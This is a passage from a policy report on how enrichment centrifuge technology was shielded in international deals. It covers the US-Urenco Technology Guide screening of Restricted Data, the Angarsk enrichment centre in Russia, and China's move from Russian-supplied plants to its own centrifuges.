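The governments were less firm about inspection. The United States had to add the plant to the list of sites that the IAEA may inspect, and the governments promised their "best endeavors" to have it inspected like Urenco's European plants. The list already had more than 100 American sites, and the IAEA could afford to visit only a few each year. France later accepted a stricter rule in the Treaty of Cardiff, which requires French plants equipped by ETC to remain under safeguards.

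The US government may not use the information for its own ends. The government had commercial reasons to want it, since it owned the American enrichment business until it privatised the company USEC in 1998. The 1990 agreement prohibits commercial or other outside use without European consent, but only for information that the NRC has accepted as proprietary, meaning a trade secret or similar. Article XI of the 1992 agreement covers any information the government obtains under that agreement, proprietary or not, and requires the prior written consent of all three Urenco governments for any outside use.

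These promises depend on American enforcement. If someone loses or leaks a secret, the NRC must tell the Europeans without delay, but only the United States can investigate a breach of American law and prosecute whoever is responsible. The Europeans can expect only a chance to give American prosecutors what they know.

### Why Urenco could not freely receive its own data

Restricted Data is the US legal category for all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, or using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category. A record of how centrifuges behave in New Mexico can therefore be Restricted Data. The record also counts as part of Urenco's technology under the 1992 agreement, which defines centrifuge technology to include information "produced by" the equipment.

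The Dutch memorandum says that Urenco needed these operating records to run the plant safely and efficiently, and to honour the performance guarantees it would give its American partners. But Restricted Data may not normally go to foreigners unless their government has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, that covers such data. The Act had detailed rules for sending American nuclear technology abroad but none for foreign technology that produced data in the United States. This gap was the main reason the governments missed their 1991 deadline.

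The Europeans argued that everything the plant produced would come from using Urenco's technology, so Urenco would learn nothing new from it. In June 1991 the US government accepted this in principle. It agreed to treat the deal as an executive agreement, which had a simpler approval procedure, provided that safeguards ensured Urenco received no Restricted Data it did not already know. Article II of the 1992 agreement turns the argument into law by stating that Urenco's access to the plant's data does not count as a communication of Restricted Data under the Act.

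The European argument is convincing for ordinary readings but weaker for rare events, because a new centrifuge model, a different electricity grid or a new kind of mistake could cause a failure that Urenco had never seen in Europe. The governments considered this a remote possibility but still wrote a procedure to catch it.

A supplementary minute from 1992 protects Urenco against the risk that the United States might claim authority over all centrifuge data. It confirms that the agreement does not restrict the use, outside the United States, of data generated outside the United States. American control could therefore apply to a reading from Eunice, New Mexico, but not to an identical one from Almelo, in the Netherlands.

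### How the Technology Guide procedure works

The most detailed version of the procedure is in the annex to an agreement that the United States signed with Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France in Paris on 24 February 2011. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office published it as *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012). The agreement covers later plants, not Eunice, but its annex closely follows the one from 1992. The basic idea is to record in advance what the Europeans already know, then compare the plant's data with that record before releasing the data.

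1. **Guide.** The European governments, through ETC and, as appropriate, Urenco or Areva, write a Technology Guide for each plant. It lists the types of classified data they expect the plant to generate. For each type, it gives the full range of possible values, including the minimum and maximum, and within that the average range. It also describes how and why values depart from the average, what kinds of malfunction occur, and what failed centrifuges can reveal. The Europeans support all this with records from other plants, including the most extreme and infrequent incidents, and may add data from prototypes and computer models.
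2. **Acceptance.** The US government reviews the guide and has to accept it before anyone can use it. The Europeans may propose updates at any time, but an accepted update applies only to data that the plant generates afterwards.
3. **Review.** Before Restricted Data goes to a European, a "derivative classifier" compares it with the guide. This is a person who applies existing classification rules to new documents. The reviewer must be a US citizen with NRC approval, and works for the plant as an employee or contractor.
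4. **Release or referral.** If the data fits the guide, it may go to Europe, by way of the NRC. If it does not, the reviewer holds it back and submits it through the NRC to the US government.
5. **Consultation.** If the US government concludes that the data may be new, it consults the European governments concerned without showing them the data. They can then try to prove that such a departure from the guide would tell the companies nothing new.
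6. **Withholding.** If the data does turn out to be new, the companies do not get it. The governments also assess whether similar surprises are likely. If they are, the United States must either find a practicable way to stop the new data from getting out or seek a section 123 agreement that would allow its return.
7. **Audit.** Every year, or at some other interval, the NRC compares a broad random sample of the plant's Restricted Data with the guide. If it finds a mismatch that may be new to the Europeans, the governments consult as before.

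The reviewer checks whether the guide covers a figure and does not have to decide how sensitive it is. A highly secret reading can go to Europe if the guide covers it, but even an unimportant reading has to stay if nobody in Europe has seen anything like it. Comparing a number with a range takes less judgement than deciding what a foreign engineer might learn from it. Descriptions of malfunctions are harder to compare, because two engineers can disagree about whether a crack is of a familiar type.

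A wide guide suits the Europeans because fewer readings will fall outside it. But to show that they have nothing to learn from the Americans, they have to justify its width with records, which means telling the US government a great deal about how badly their machines can fail. The ban on using transferred information for other purposes is therefore important to this procedure too.

The procedure also depends on a reviewer who works for the company that wants to send the data. The NRC's approval and audits partly offset this, but audits happen after the data has been sent, and the NRC can't retrieve what a European engineer has already read. The annex requires only a "good faith effort" from the reviewer and states that having European technical staff at the plant limits what the review can do. The staff see the machines every day, and the reviewer will never see some of what they learn.

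### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the guide for a plant with 50,000 centrifuges gives an average range of 10 to 30 failures a year, with outer limits of 0 and 100. The upper limit comes from a European plant that lost 100 machines after a power cut, and the guide describes that incident.

In its first year, the American plant loses 22 centrifuges. The number is within the average range, so the reviewer approves it and the NRC forwards it to Europe. The next year, a power cut raises the number to 70, which is well above average. The reviewer approves this number too, because it is within the outer limits and the guide describes its cause.

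In the third year, 180 centrifuges fail. The reviewer withholds the figure and refers it to the US government, which decides that it may be new to the Europeans and asks them what they know about unusually high failure rates, without telling them the number. If they can produce records of a prototype test in which machines of the same type failed, for the same reason, at a rate equal to 250 a year in a plant of this size, they would learn nothing from the figure of 180, and the United States could release it. If their worst case is still the 100 machines lost in Europe, the United States keeps the figure to itself. The governments then have to consider whether another such year is likely.

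The Europeans can learn something even from a refusal. They can infer from the consultation that the failure rate was outside the guide's limits, and since it can't be below zero, it must have been above 100. Their technicians may also have been at the plant and seen the broken machines.

The more serious drawback is that the procedure withholds the data European engineers would most want. They learn little from a normal year with 22 failures, but 180 unexplained failures might point to a fault that also threatens their plants at home. The annex has no exception for urgent safety problems, so the engineers must wait for a consultation between governments or for a cooperation agreement, which could take much longer.

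### How far the same rules apply at Eunice

The 1992 annex, which governs Eunice, has the same main steps. It requires a guide with full and average ranges, American acceptance of the guide, a review before release, consultation without disclosing the data, and periodic NRC audits. It also offers the same two remedies if more new data is likely. It differs in who takes part and what happens to new data.

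| | 1992 annex (Eunice) | 2011 annex (later plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the guide | Urenco | The four European governments, through ETC and, as appropriate, Urenco or Areva |
| Reviewer | A person with NRC approval who works for LES or under contract to it | The same for the new plant, but the person must be a US citizen |
| Test of novelty | Whether the data is new to Urenco | Whether it is new to ETC, Urenco or Areva, as appropriate |
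| New data | Stays in the United States if Urenco has not already had access to it | Stays in the United States |

The exception in the last row covers the technicians. If a Urenco employee at Eunice has already seen an unusual reading, the 1992 text does not require anyone to pretend that Urenco does not know about it. The 2011 annex drops this wording, which makes it stricter on paper, but employees will know what they have seen regardless. The annex still recognises that European staff at the plant limit what the reviewer can do.

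The 2011 annex also restricts access to data within ETC by nationality. If data is familiar to ETC but new to Areva, ETC may receive it but may not show it to its French employees. If the data is new to Urenco, ETC may not show it to its British, German or Dutch employees. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, a French and a British rotor engineer with the same clearance and need to know can read the same drawing. The American rule could bar one of them from reading it because their country's enrichment company had not seen the data before.

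The 1992 agreement has no such provision because it was written before ETC existed. France is not a party to the agreement, which forbids the transfer of Restricted Data from Eunice to any country outside it. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, however, the four European governments are to help ETC obtain technology that arises in plants using its machines. Article II.9 of the treaty gives the 1992 agreement priority by forbidding the four governments to take any action under the treaty that would impede it (copy attached to an NRC email by Smith, 2007, *Cardiff Agreement*).

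Outsiders have little evidence of how well the screening works, because the guides and the readings that the NRC audits both describe classified data. The governments have at least kept the arrangement. Its first 30 years ended on 1 February 2025, when it was due to continue automatically for another 15 unless one side had given a year's notice. Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the three Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*, an entry in the Dutch treaty database, shows no termination. Britain negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States because it was leaving Euratom, the European Union's nuclear treaty organisation. The UK government (2018) included a statement in the new agreement affirming continued cooperation under the 1992 agreement.

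### The plants that the 2011 agreement serves

The governments negotiated the 2011 agreement because Areva wanted to build its own American plant with ETC centrifuges, and the 1992 agreement covered only the plant that Urenco had planned with its partners. The 2011 agreement applies to any plant in the United States that uses ETC technology and belongs to Urenco or Areva, except Eunice. It also limits access to Restricted Data from these plants to nationals of the five countries, unless all five governments consent in writing.

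Areva announced the Eagle Rock plant, in Bonneville County, Idaho, in 2008. It suspended the project in 2011, and in 2018 its successor, Orano, asked the NRC to terminate the licence, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NRC accepted Orano's license application for the Project Ike enrichment facility* (2026). The agreement meant for the plant took effect on 31 January 2012, after the suspension, and no enrichment plant has yet operated under it.

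Orano's current project could be the first. In September 2024 the company chose a site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for Project IKE, a centrifuge plant that would cost nearly $5 billion. The US Department of Energy selected the project for $900 million of funding in January 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Orano submits environmental report for Project IKE*). Orano completed its licence application on 27 March (Orano 2026), and the NRC accepted it for review on 21 May. The NRC aims to finish the review in April 2027, partly because the design resembles that of Eagle Rock, which it has already approved.

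Documents differ on how far the plant may enrich uranium. An NRC document gives a maximum of 8% uranium-235, while a Federal Register notice from June 2026 gives 10%. Both limits are higher than most power reactors need and far below weapons grade. According to the notice, the plant could run for up to 40 years, so it could still be operating after the agreement's first 30-year term ends in 2042. The agreement renews automatically for 15 years at a time unless a government gives notice. If it ends, its rules on peaceful use and secrecy will still apply for as long as any of the technology remains in the United States.

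If Project IKE uses ETC centrifuges, it would fall under the 2011 agreement, which defines Areva to include its legal successors. Orano would also be better placed to help write a Technology Guide than Areva was. Areva had officially opened its first centrifuge plant only two months before the governments signed the agreement, so much of the data from an American plant might have been new to it. Orano now has about 15 years of production records from Georges Besse II, and the more failures it has already documented in France, the less data the United States will have to withhold from it in Tennessee.

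## How Angarsk gave shareholders enriched uranium but no technology

The foreign shareholders of the International Uranium Enrichment Centre (IUEC) at Angarsk, a city in southern Siberia, have no centrifuges on their own land, unlike Urenco's American partners and Areva. They own part of a company that buys enrichment from the Russian plant next door. Russia promised that the company would serve them regardless of world politics. The arrangement keeps Russian centrifuge designs away from the shareholders but makes them depend on Russia for every delivery.

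### From an offer to Iran to a company in Siberia

The idea came out of the dispute over Iran's enrichment programme. In November 2005 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, went to Iran to propose a jointly owned enrichment venture, according to Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, a late-2008 study published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American disarmament group. Iran would have sent partly processed uranium to Russia, where existing plants would have converted it to hexafluoride and enriched it for Iranian power stations, so Iran would have had fuel without needing centrifuges.

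Iran dismissed the offer. Days before a Russian delegation was due to discuss it in January 2006, Iran announced that it would restart enrichment at home. It had already struggled to get uranium from Eurodif, the French plant it partly owned.

At a summit of former Soviet states on 25 January 2006, President Vladimir Putin proposed a network of international centres that would enrich uranium under IAEA control for any country that kept its non-proliferation commitments. Six days later he said that Iran could join too, but it never did. Other governments later discussed plants on Iranian soil instead.

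Russia described its plan in a letter that the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/708, *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007). Russia wrote that the scheme's "main assurance" was that a country in good standing would receive the services guaranteed to it, "whatever the turn of events". Russia was trying to reassure governments that if they gave up their own enrichment plants, their supplier would not later refuse to deliver for political reasons.

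Kazakhstan joined first, although its only power reactor had closed in 1999 and it had no use for reactor fuel. But it did have a great deal of uranium. In US Embassy Astana's *Kazakhstan Signs Agreement on Creation of International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2007), a leaked cable, American diplomats explained that the state company Kazatomprom wanted to earn more from its uranium by taking part in the later steps of making fuel. They also observed that the ban on transferring technology met non-proliferation standards and kept Kazatomprom from competing directly with Russia's enrichment industry.

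The two governments signed the founding agreement in Astana on 10 May 2007. It took effect on 3 August, and the founders registered the company in September.

### Who bought shares

At first Tenex, Russia's state uranium exporter, held 90% of the shares and Kazatomprom 10%. Tenex's director, Aleksey Grigoriev, told American diplomats that other countries would buy shares from Tenex until its stake fell to 51%. He named Armenia, Ukraine, South Korea, Finland and Japan as prospective buyers, according to US Embassy Moscow's *Angarsk International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2007).

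To join, a country must comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and make an agreement with both founding governments, usually by exchanging diplomatic notes. It then names a company to buy the shares. Kazakhstan can therefore keep a new member out, even though it owns only a tenth of the centre. Russia approved Ukraine's entry in February 2009 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Ukraine is joining Angarsk center*, 2009), but Kazakhstan did not approve it until almost a year later. Ukraine's state company Nuclear Fuel became a shareholder on 5 October 2010.

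Armenia took even longer to join. It signed an agreement with Russia in February 2008, and Loukianova's study already counts it as a member, but it did not buy its 10% stake until 2012, which left Russia with 70%. Uzbekistan had turned down an invitation in 2007. Mongolia was about to sign an agreement in late 2010, according to the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, but in mid-2012 neither it nor South Korea, Finland or Japan was a shareholder.

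The shares were cheap. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is finally joining the Angarsk center* (2010) estimated the price of Ukraine's 10% at $200 million, but Ukraine paid 2.6 million rubles, according to the panel's *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). Armenia paid the same amount in 2012, when it was worth $77,530. That price would value the whole company at about $775,000, far too little to buy an enrichment plant, so the payment was closer to a membership fee.

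### How the centre works

The centre started without any centrifuges. In *International Uranium Enrichment Centre (IUEC) in Angarsk (Russia)*, Ruchkin (2007) wrote that the centre would place orders with the Angarsk Electrolysis Chemical Combine, the existing plant on the site. Later the combine might exchange some of its capacity for shares in the centre. Under the founding agreement, the centre was also expected to buy shares in the combine. But Russia had no plans to install extra centrifuges for the centre, and in 2008 Loukianova still described it as a company that bought enrichment under contract.

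Ukraine's 2012 contract shows how an order works. Ukraine supplies natural uranium, and the centre has it enriched at Angarsk. The enriched uranium goes to TVEL, Rosatom's fuel manufacturer, which makes it into fuel assemblies and ships them to Ukraine. According to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre*, Ukraine had previously paid for enrichment as part of the price of finished TVEL fuel. Its shareholding let it buy the enriched uranium on better terms. The uranium would still leave Russia only inside finished fuel, at least until Ukraine opened its own fuel factory, planned for 2015.

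Customers do not have to own shares, but Grigoriev told the diplomats that shareholders would have priority for supplies and receive part of any profits. He also said that Tenex might subsidise the price of enrichment at first to attract customers, which would have left less profit to distribute.

The technology clause in Angarsk's founding agreement is broader than anything in the Urenco treaties. The Government of Kazakhstan's resolution *Об утверждении Соглашения между Правительством Республики Казахстан и Правительством Российской Федерации* (2007) contains the agreement's full text. The clause, Article 9, bars Russia from transferring enrichment technology, or any related equipment, instruments, materials or design solutions, in whole or in part, to Kazakhstan, any other member country, their companies or citizens, or the centre itself. Article 12 also bars the transfer of state secrets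 under the agreement.

Russia can use such a simple rule because its partners do no work that requires knowledge of centrifuges. At Angarsk, Russians run a Russian plant, so nobody has to clear foreign staff, as at Tricastin, or screen data for foreign engineers, as in New Mexico. The shareholders have a right to help manage the centre and to receive the production and business information they need to do so. But the centre is a trading company, so its managers can learn about orders, prices and delivery dates but not how to run a cascade. The shareholders therefore get neither design nor operating know-how. Their representatives may enter the combine's site only as Russian law allows.

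The shareholders also have fewer opportunities for misuse than the operator of a black-box plant, because they have no cascades to reconfigure. They could still misuse the enriched uranium, since a small secret centrifuge plant could quickly enrich it from fuel grade to weapons grade. Article 5 therefore requires that enriched uranium exported by the centre be made into fuel for power stations, and Article 10 forbids any military use and requires IAEA safeguards on the uranium in Kazakhstan.

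IAEA safeguards apply in Russia only where Russia's agreement with the agency provides for them. Russia put the Angarsk combine on the list of sites that the agency may inspect. Loukianova found that talks about how to carry out the inspections went slowly, partly because Russia wanted inspectors to check the uranium without learning about the centrifuges and partly because it was unclear who would pay.

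### How much the shareholders received

Published accounts of the centre give contracts and dates but almost no quantities. World Nuclear News expected the first shipment for Ukraine before the end of 2012 but did not give its size. Rosatom's *IUEC expects to sign an agreement with Ukraine* (2015) reports that three years later the centre's chief executive, Alexei Lebedev, was still negotiating technical details of an agreement on Ukrainian uranium deliveries, which he hoped to sign in spring 2016. The newsletter also states that Ukraine was sending uranium to Russia for enrichment, again without a figure. Published accounts contain even less information about Armenia and Kazakhstan.

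The Angarsk combine could supply 2.6 million SWU a year in 2009, according to a chronology in WISE Uranium Project's *New Uranium Conversion/Enrichment and Nuclear Fuel Plant Projects*, and Rosatom planned to raise this to 4 million. Ukraine has 15 reactors. If each needed 140,000 SWU a year, the figure for a large reactor, Ukraine would use 2.1 million SWU a year, about 80% of Angarsk's 2009 capacity. A tenth of that capacity would have supplied fewer than two such reactors. So if the 10% share was meant to cover Ukraine's needs, it could not have been a claim on 10% of the plant's capacity. The founding agreement does not set a quantity for anyone.

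The centre's importance as a supplier is hard to judge without delivery figures. Ukraine's reactors already ran on Russian fuel before the country joined, and the same manufacturer would have kept making that fuel without the centre. The centre may have changed the price and the paperwork more than the amount of enriched uranium that reached those reactors.

### Whether members had to give up enrichment

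Accounts of the centre disagree about whether a country had to renounce enrichment at home to join. Loukianova's NTI study states that the centre's charter requires members to forgo it and that all those joining had done so. The IAEA's description, *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*, states that the project offers access to enrichment without "restricting development of national nuclear fuel cycle programmes". INFCIRC/708 falls between the two, describing the centre as "oriented chiefly" to states that are not developing enrichment on their territory.

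Article 3 of the Angarsk centre's founding agreement repeats the wording of the IAEA document INFCIRC/708. It says the centre is chiefly for companies from states that are not developing enrichment capacity, which leaves room for companies from other states. Article 5 requires new members to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agree with the centre's aims. Neither article commits members to staying out of enrichment. The preamble notes that Kazakhstan had no enrichment plant when it signed, but does not commit it to remaining without one.

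The charter is a separate document that the founding companies approved with their governments' consent, and it could in theory be stricter than the agreement. Loukianova's source for its contents is a 2008 report by the American and Russian academies of sciences, not the charter itself. The claim may go back to an earlier version of the plan. *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!*, a blog post from October (Loukianova, 2008), summarised the original concept as membership for countries "not envisaging" sensitive technologies of their own. Ruchkin's account, written a month before the founders signed, is already milder. It lists "discouraging" home enrichment among the centre's aims and describes members as countries that "may voluntarily choose" to rely on foreign supply.

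The founding agreement does not make renouncing domestic enrichment a condition of joining the centre, though individual members may have promised to do so. In October 2012 Ukraine's energy minister, Yuriy Boiko, said that his country had undertaken not to convert or enrich uranium at home, according to an Interfax report that WISE Uranium Project reproduces. Loukianova also reported a Kazakh commitment. These promises could have come from other negotiations with Russia, which was selling both countries much more than enrichment.

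Angarsk is a weaker tool against the spread of enrichment than some descriptions suggest. Russia withheld its own technology and offered a service that might make a national plant seem unnecessary, but a member could later start a centrifuge programme without breaking the agreement, as long as it complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Kazatomprom's other enrichment company

Kazakhstan and Russia also own the Uranium Enrichment Centre (UEC), which is easy to confuse with the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk. They founded the UEC in 2006 as an equal partnership to enrich uranium for Kazatomprom and Tenex. It considered adding capacity at Angarsk but shelved the plan in 2010 and relied instead on a larger plant at Novouralsk in the Urals, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with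 Russia*. In 2013 it acquired a quarter of that plant.

| | International Uranium Enrichment Centre (IUEC) | Uranium Enrichment Centre (UEC) |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2007 | 2006 |
| Open to other countries | Yes | No, a Russian-Kazakh venture |
| Source of enrichment | Orders from the combine at Angarsk | The plant at Novouralsk, of which it owns 25% plus one share |
| Kazatomprom's holding | 10% | 50% until 2020, then one share |

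In 2020, Kazatomprom sold all but one share of its half of the UEC to TVEL for 6.253 billion rubles, or about $100 million (World Nuclear News' *Kazakh-Russian enrichment JV completes share sale*). It attributed the decision to its "value-driven strategy" and to conditions in the enrichment market (World Nuclear News' *Kazatomprom to sell stake in enrichment JV*). The stake, half of a company that owned a quarter of an actual enrichment plant, sold for well over a thousand times what Armenia had paid for a tenth of the IUEC.

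Kazatomprom's one remaining share still guarantees it access to Russian enrichment through the UEC, and it has used that access. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the UEC made its first delivery of enriched uranium to Kazakhstan in 2021, for a Kazakh-Chinese factory that makes fuel for reactors in China. The best-documented delivery to any of the IUEC's foreign shareholders therefore came from the UEC, not the IUEC.

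Kazatomprom could sell almost its whole investment and keep the service because Russia supplied the enriched uranium under an agreement, and one share was enough to keep that agreement going. A 10% stake in the IUEC likewise adds little as long as Russia is willing to deliver, and it gives the shareholder no centrifuges to use if Russia refuses.

### How the promise of supply held up

The founding agreement gives shareholders very little recourse if the centre fails to deliver. It makes guaranteed access to enrichment the centre's main task but sets no quantity, price or penalty. Governments settle disputes by negotiation. A joint commission, with equal numbers of members from Russia and Kazakhstan, can only make recommendations, and must do so by consensus. The Treaty of Cardiff, by contrast, gives Urenco and Orano a right to the centrifuges they need and forbids ETC from favouring one customer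 over another. Ruchkin's draft structure for the centre included a Russian government guarantee of the contract for enrichment services, but the guarantor was also the supplier, since the Russian state owned the plant and controlled exports.

If the agreement ends, the clauses on peaceful use continue to bind both governments until the uranium is used up or no longer usable, but the clause on guaranteed access lapses. A former partner would still have to account for its enriched uranium but could not rely on the agreement to get more.

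Russia's conflict with Ukraine tested the promise far more severely than the people who made it can have expected. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, yet the centre was still working with Ukraine on uranium deliveries at the end of 2015. The full-scale invasion of February 2022 ended supply. That June, the American company Westinghouse agreed to provide all the fuel for Ukraine's reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Ukraine*. Energoatom, which runs the reactors, also refused to buy any more Russian uranium (Ukrainian News Agency's *Energoatom Refuses To Purchase Uranium Concentrate In Russia*).

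On 5 February 2023 Ukraine imposed sanctions on the centre, in which a Ukrainian state company had bought a tenth of the shares. The sanctions run for 50 years, according to BlackSeaNews' entry on the *International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC*. It is unclear what has happened to the shares.

A supply guarantee is of little use to a country whose supplier is invading it. The IAEA-controlled fuel reserve at Angarsk, meant for countries that cannot buy fuel for political reasons, is also on Russian territory. Russia could argue that it never broke its word, since the customer was the one who left. That would be a fair reading of INFCIRC/708, which commits Russia to deliver but does not address whether the customer will be able to accept delivery.

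Ukraine got through the break because enriched uranium is much the same whoever makes it, and other companies sell it. In November 2023 Urenco agreed to supply Energoatom until 2035, with an option to continue until 2043, according to Energoatom (2023). The arrangement also needs help from the British government, which in June 2026 confirmed a £210 million loan guarantee to support two years of deliveries, the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) announced. Ukraine now depends on a supplier it has better reasons to trust, but it has no more access to Urenco's centrifuge designs than it had to Russia's.

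Armenia's current position is harder to establish. The IAEA's undated description lists it as a member, but there is little public evidence of what Armenia has gained from its stake since 2012.

Kazakhstan has stayed in the centre and is tying itself more closely to Rosatom. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium and Nuclear Power in Kazakhstan*, which covers events up to September 2026, still lists Kazatomprom's 10% stake. Kazatomprom does not buy enrichment every year, though. Its processing expenses fell by 49% in 2025 because it bought no enrichment services, according to Freedom Broker's *Kazatomprom*, a brokerage note on the company's results. The founding agreement renews automatically every ten years, and a government that wanted to leave when the current term ends in August 2027 had to give notice by August 2026. In September 2026 Rosatom signed the contract to build Kazakhstan's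 first large nuclear power station, a two-reactor plant with a capacity of 2,400 megawatts (World Nuclear News' *Rosatom signs EPC contract for Kazakhstan nuclear plant* (2026)). A Russian state loan will support the project, and the first reactor should start in 2034. At the usual rate the two reactors would need about 340,000 SWU a year, so Kazakhstan will then need enriched uranium regularly.

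Kazakhstan is less exposed than Ukraine was because Russia, in turn, wants Kazakh uranium. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025, and Rosatom's mining subsidiary, Uranium One, is trying to buy more of it. Kazatomprom's shareholders declined to approve one such sale, and the company is putting it to a second vote, according to Radio Azattyq's *«Казатомпром» повторно вынесет на голосование сделку по продаже урана российской компании*.

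## Whether the know-how stayed secret

China has gone further than any other buyer of black-box enrichment plants towards making its own centrifuges. Russia built complete plants for China from the 1990s onwards without handing over the design, and most of China's enrichment capacity now comes from machines made domestically. China had worked on centrifuges for decades before the first Russian machine arrived and had other sources to learn from, so its own production does not by itself show that the black box failed.

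### What Russia sold to China

Russia and China signed an agreement in December 1992, a year after the Soviet Union broke up, when Russia's atomic energy ministry badly needed foreign money. In March 1993 they signed a contract for a plant of 500,000 SWU a year near Hanzhong, in Shaanxi province. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004) gives an estimated price of $150 million and describes the plant as part of a package in which China also agreed to buy Russian reactors. The ministry started a pilot cascade in 1994 to train Chinese workers, and the first phase of the plant opened in 1997, a year early. Russia eventually supplied capacity of 1.5 million SWU a year in four phases, three at Hanzhong and one at Lanzhou, in Gansu province.

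Chinese staff ran the cascades, but accounts differ on how much of the construction the Chinese did. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Yevgeny Adamov, then Russia's atomic energy minister, said that Russia was building the plant on a turnkey basis with no transfer of technology. *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Zhang, 2015), a study by a Harvard researcher, states that Russia supplied the centrifuges and technical help while the Chinese built the plants.

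Russia protected the design in several ways. The ministry signed an agreement with its Chinese counterpart on confidential information and the protection of equipment. Covers hid some sensitive equipment, though not the centrifuges, whose casings concealed the rotors. Russia also sold old models. Adamov's predecessor, Victor Mikhailov, said the technology was 15 years old and that Russia's own plants would soon have machines 1.5 to 2 times as good. Anyone who copied the Chinese plants would therefore start well behind. One Russian who worked on the project was still uneasy, saying they were doing it "at our own peril" but that "the money is good."

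The Russian machines are also much smaller than Urenco's. The rotor is about half a metre long, and Zhang gives an output of about 2.5 SWU a year for the sixth-generation model, which he believes Russia supplied in the first three phases. Those phases had a combined capacity of 1 million SWU a year, so they needed about 400,000 centrifuges. The same capacity would take 10,000 European machines of 100 SWU each. A supplier can check 10,000 casings for signs of tampering much more easily than 400,000.

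### How China came to make its own machines

China began centrifuge research in 1958 and gave it more emphasis from the mid-1970s. Its early work differed from Russia's. Russian centrifuges were then all subcritical, with rotors short enough to run below the first speed at which they would bend and vibrate violently. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in satellite imagery, recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *China's New Centrifuge Plants* (2013) that in 1981 Chinese engineers built a supercritical machine, which runs above that speed, based on "materials published abroad".

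A pilot plant at Hanzhong followed in the mid-1980s, apparently with supercritical centrifuges. It did not work well, and in the early 1990s China decided to replace it with the Russian plant. The China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state company that runs the plants, then began what Zhang calls the "localization" of the imported technology, while also designing its own centrifuges. Its research institute in Tianjin produced the first of these in 2002. CNNC started building a demonstration plant next to the Russian one at Lanzhou in 2007 and opened it in July 2010 with a capacity of about 500,000 SWU a year.

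CNNC announced in 2013 that it had "fully grasped" the technology, according to World Nuclear News' *China builds uranium enrichment centrifuge*. In 2018 it said that a new generation of centrifuges was in production at Hanzhong and that it owned the intellectual property (World Nuclear News' *China launches new uranium enrichment centrifuges*).

Russia and China agreed on the fourth phase in May 2008, eleven months after CNNC began its demonstration plant. This time Russia apparently supplied seventh- and eighth-generation machines. It may have had little choice, since China now had its own centrifuge and less reason to buy an old one. The fourth phase was the last. Adamov had offered to build "as many uranium enrichment plants in China as the Chinese want", but China wanted only one more than Russia had already planned.

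### How Zhang estimates China's capacity

China does not publish its enrichment capacity. Zhang finds the plants on satellite images, measures the floor area of the enrichment halls and multiplies it by the SWU that a square metre should provide. He compares the results with Chinese publications and with what Chinese experts tell him. Plants of known capacity provide the conversion factor:

| Plant | Centrifuges | In operation | SWU a year | Floor area (m²) | SWU per m² |
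|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanzhong 1 | Russian | 1997 | 200,000 | 8,800 | 23 |
| Hanzhong 2 | Russian | 1999 | 300,000 | 16,500 | 18 |
| Lanzhou 1 | Russian | 2001 | 500,000 | 25,600 | 20 |
| Lanzhou 2 (demonstration) | Chinese | 2010 | 500,000 | 18,750 | 27 |
| Hanzhong 3 | Russian, newer models | 2013 | 500,000 | 16,200 | 31 |

A hall at Emeishan, in Sichuan province, has a floor area of 29,700 square metres. At 27 SWU per square metre, it would provide about 800,000 SWU a year, which matches Zhang's estimate. Zhang added up the capacity of such halls and estimated that China's civilian plants could provide about 4.5 million SWU a year in 2015, about twice the World Nuclear Association's figure of 2.2 million for 2014.

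Zhang also used floor area to compare Chinese and Russian centrifuges. The first three Russian phases average about 20 SWU per square metre and the Chinese plants about 28. He concluded that the Chinese machine was about 40% better than Russia's sixth generation and was approaching the eighth. By the figures he cites, a machine 40% better would produce 3.5 SWU a year, which is closer to the seventh generation (3.2) than to the eighth (4.2).

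The comparison depends on how many shelves high the centrifuges are stacked. Zhang assumed three shelves in both countries' plants, but Russian engineers have used three to seven. If the Chinese halls had four shelves and the Russian ones three, the Chinese centrifuge would be only 5% better. Nearly all the figures for the Chinese halls also depend on the 500,000 SWU reported for the demonstration plant, because Zhang scaled the others from it.

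Lewis looked at the same sites in 2013 and reached the opposite conclusion about Chinese progress. He calculated 13 to 14 SWU per square metre for the Chinese halls and thought that China had "a way to go" before it caught up with Russia. He and Zhang measured nearly the same floor area at Lanzhou, but Lewis seems to have treated two halls as one plant of 500,000 SWU, while Zhang counted two plants of 500,000 each. They disagreed even more about a Chinese-built plant at Hanzhong with 18,000 square metres of floor. Lewis estimated its capacity at 250,000 SWU a year and Zhang at 1.2 million, partly because Chinese experts had told Zhang that its stacks were twice as high. World Nuclear News has since used the higher figure. Zhang's estimate is probably better, but satellite images can't show how many levels of centrifuges are stacked inside a building.

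Zhang's later estimates show China's enrichment capacity growing very fast. He put it at about 7.8 million SWU a year in 2020, in a paper that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center published with its *How much nuclear weapons material might China make*. *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023* (Zhang 2023) gives a figure of about 11 million. In September 2026, Zhang (2026) expected capacity to reach about 14.4 million by the end of the year or in 2027, as new plants at Lanzhou and Hanzhong start up. That total excludes another new plant at Emeishan, which would add 1.5 to 2 million.

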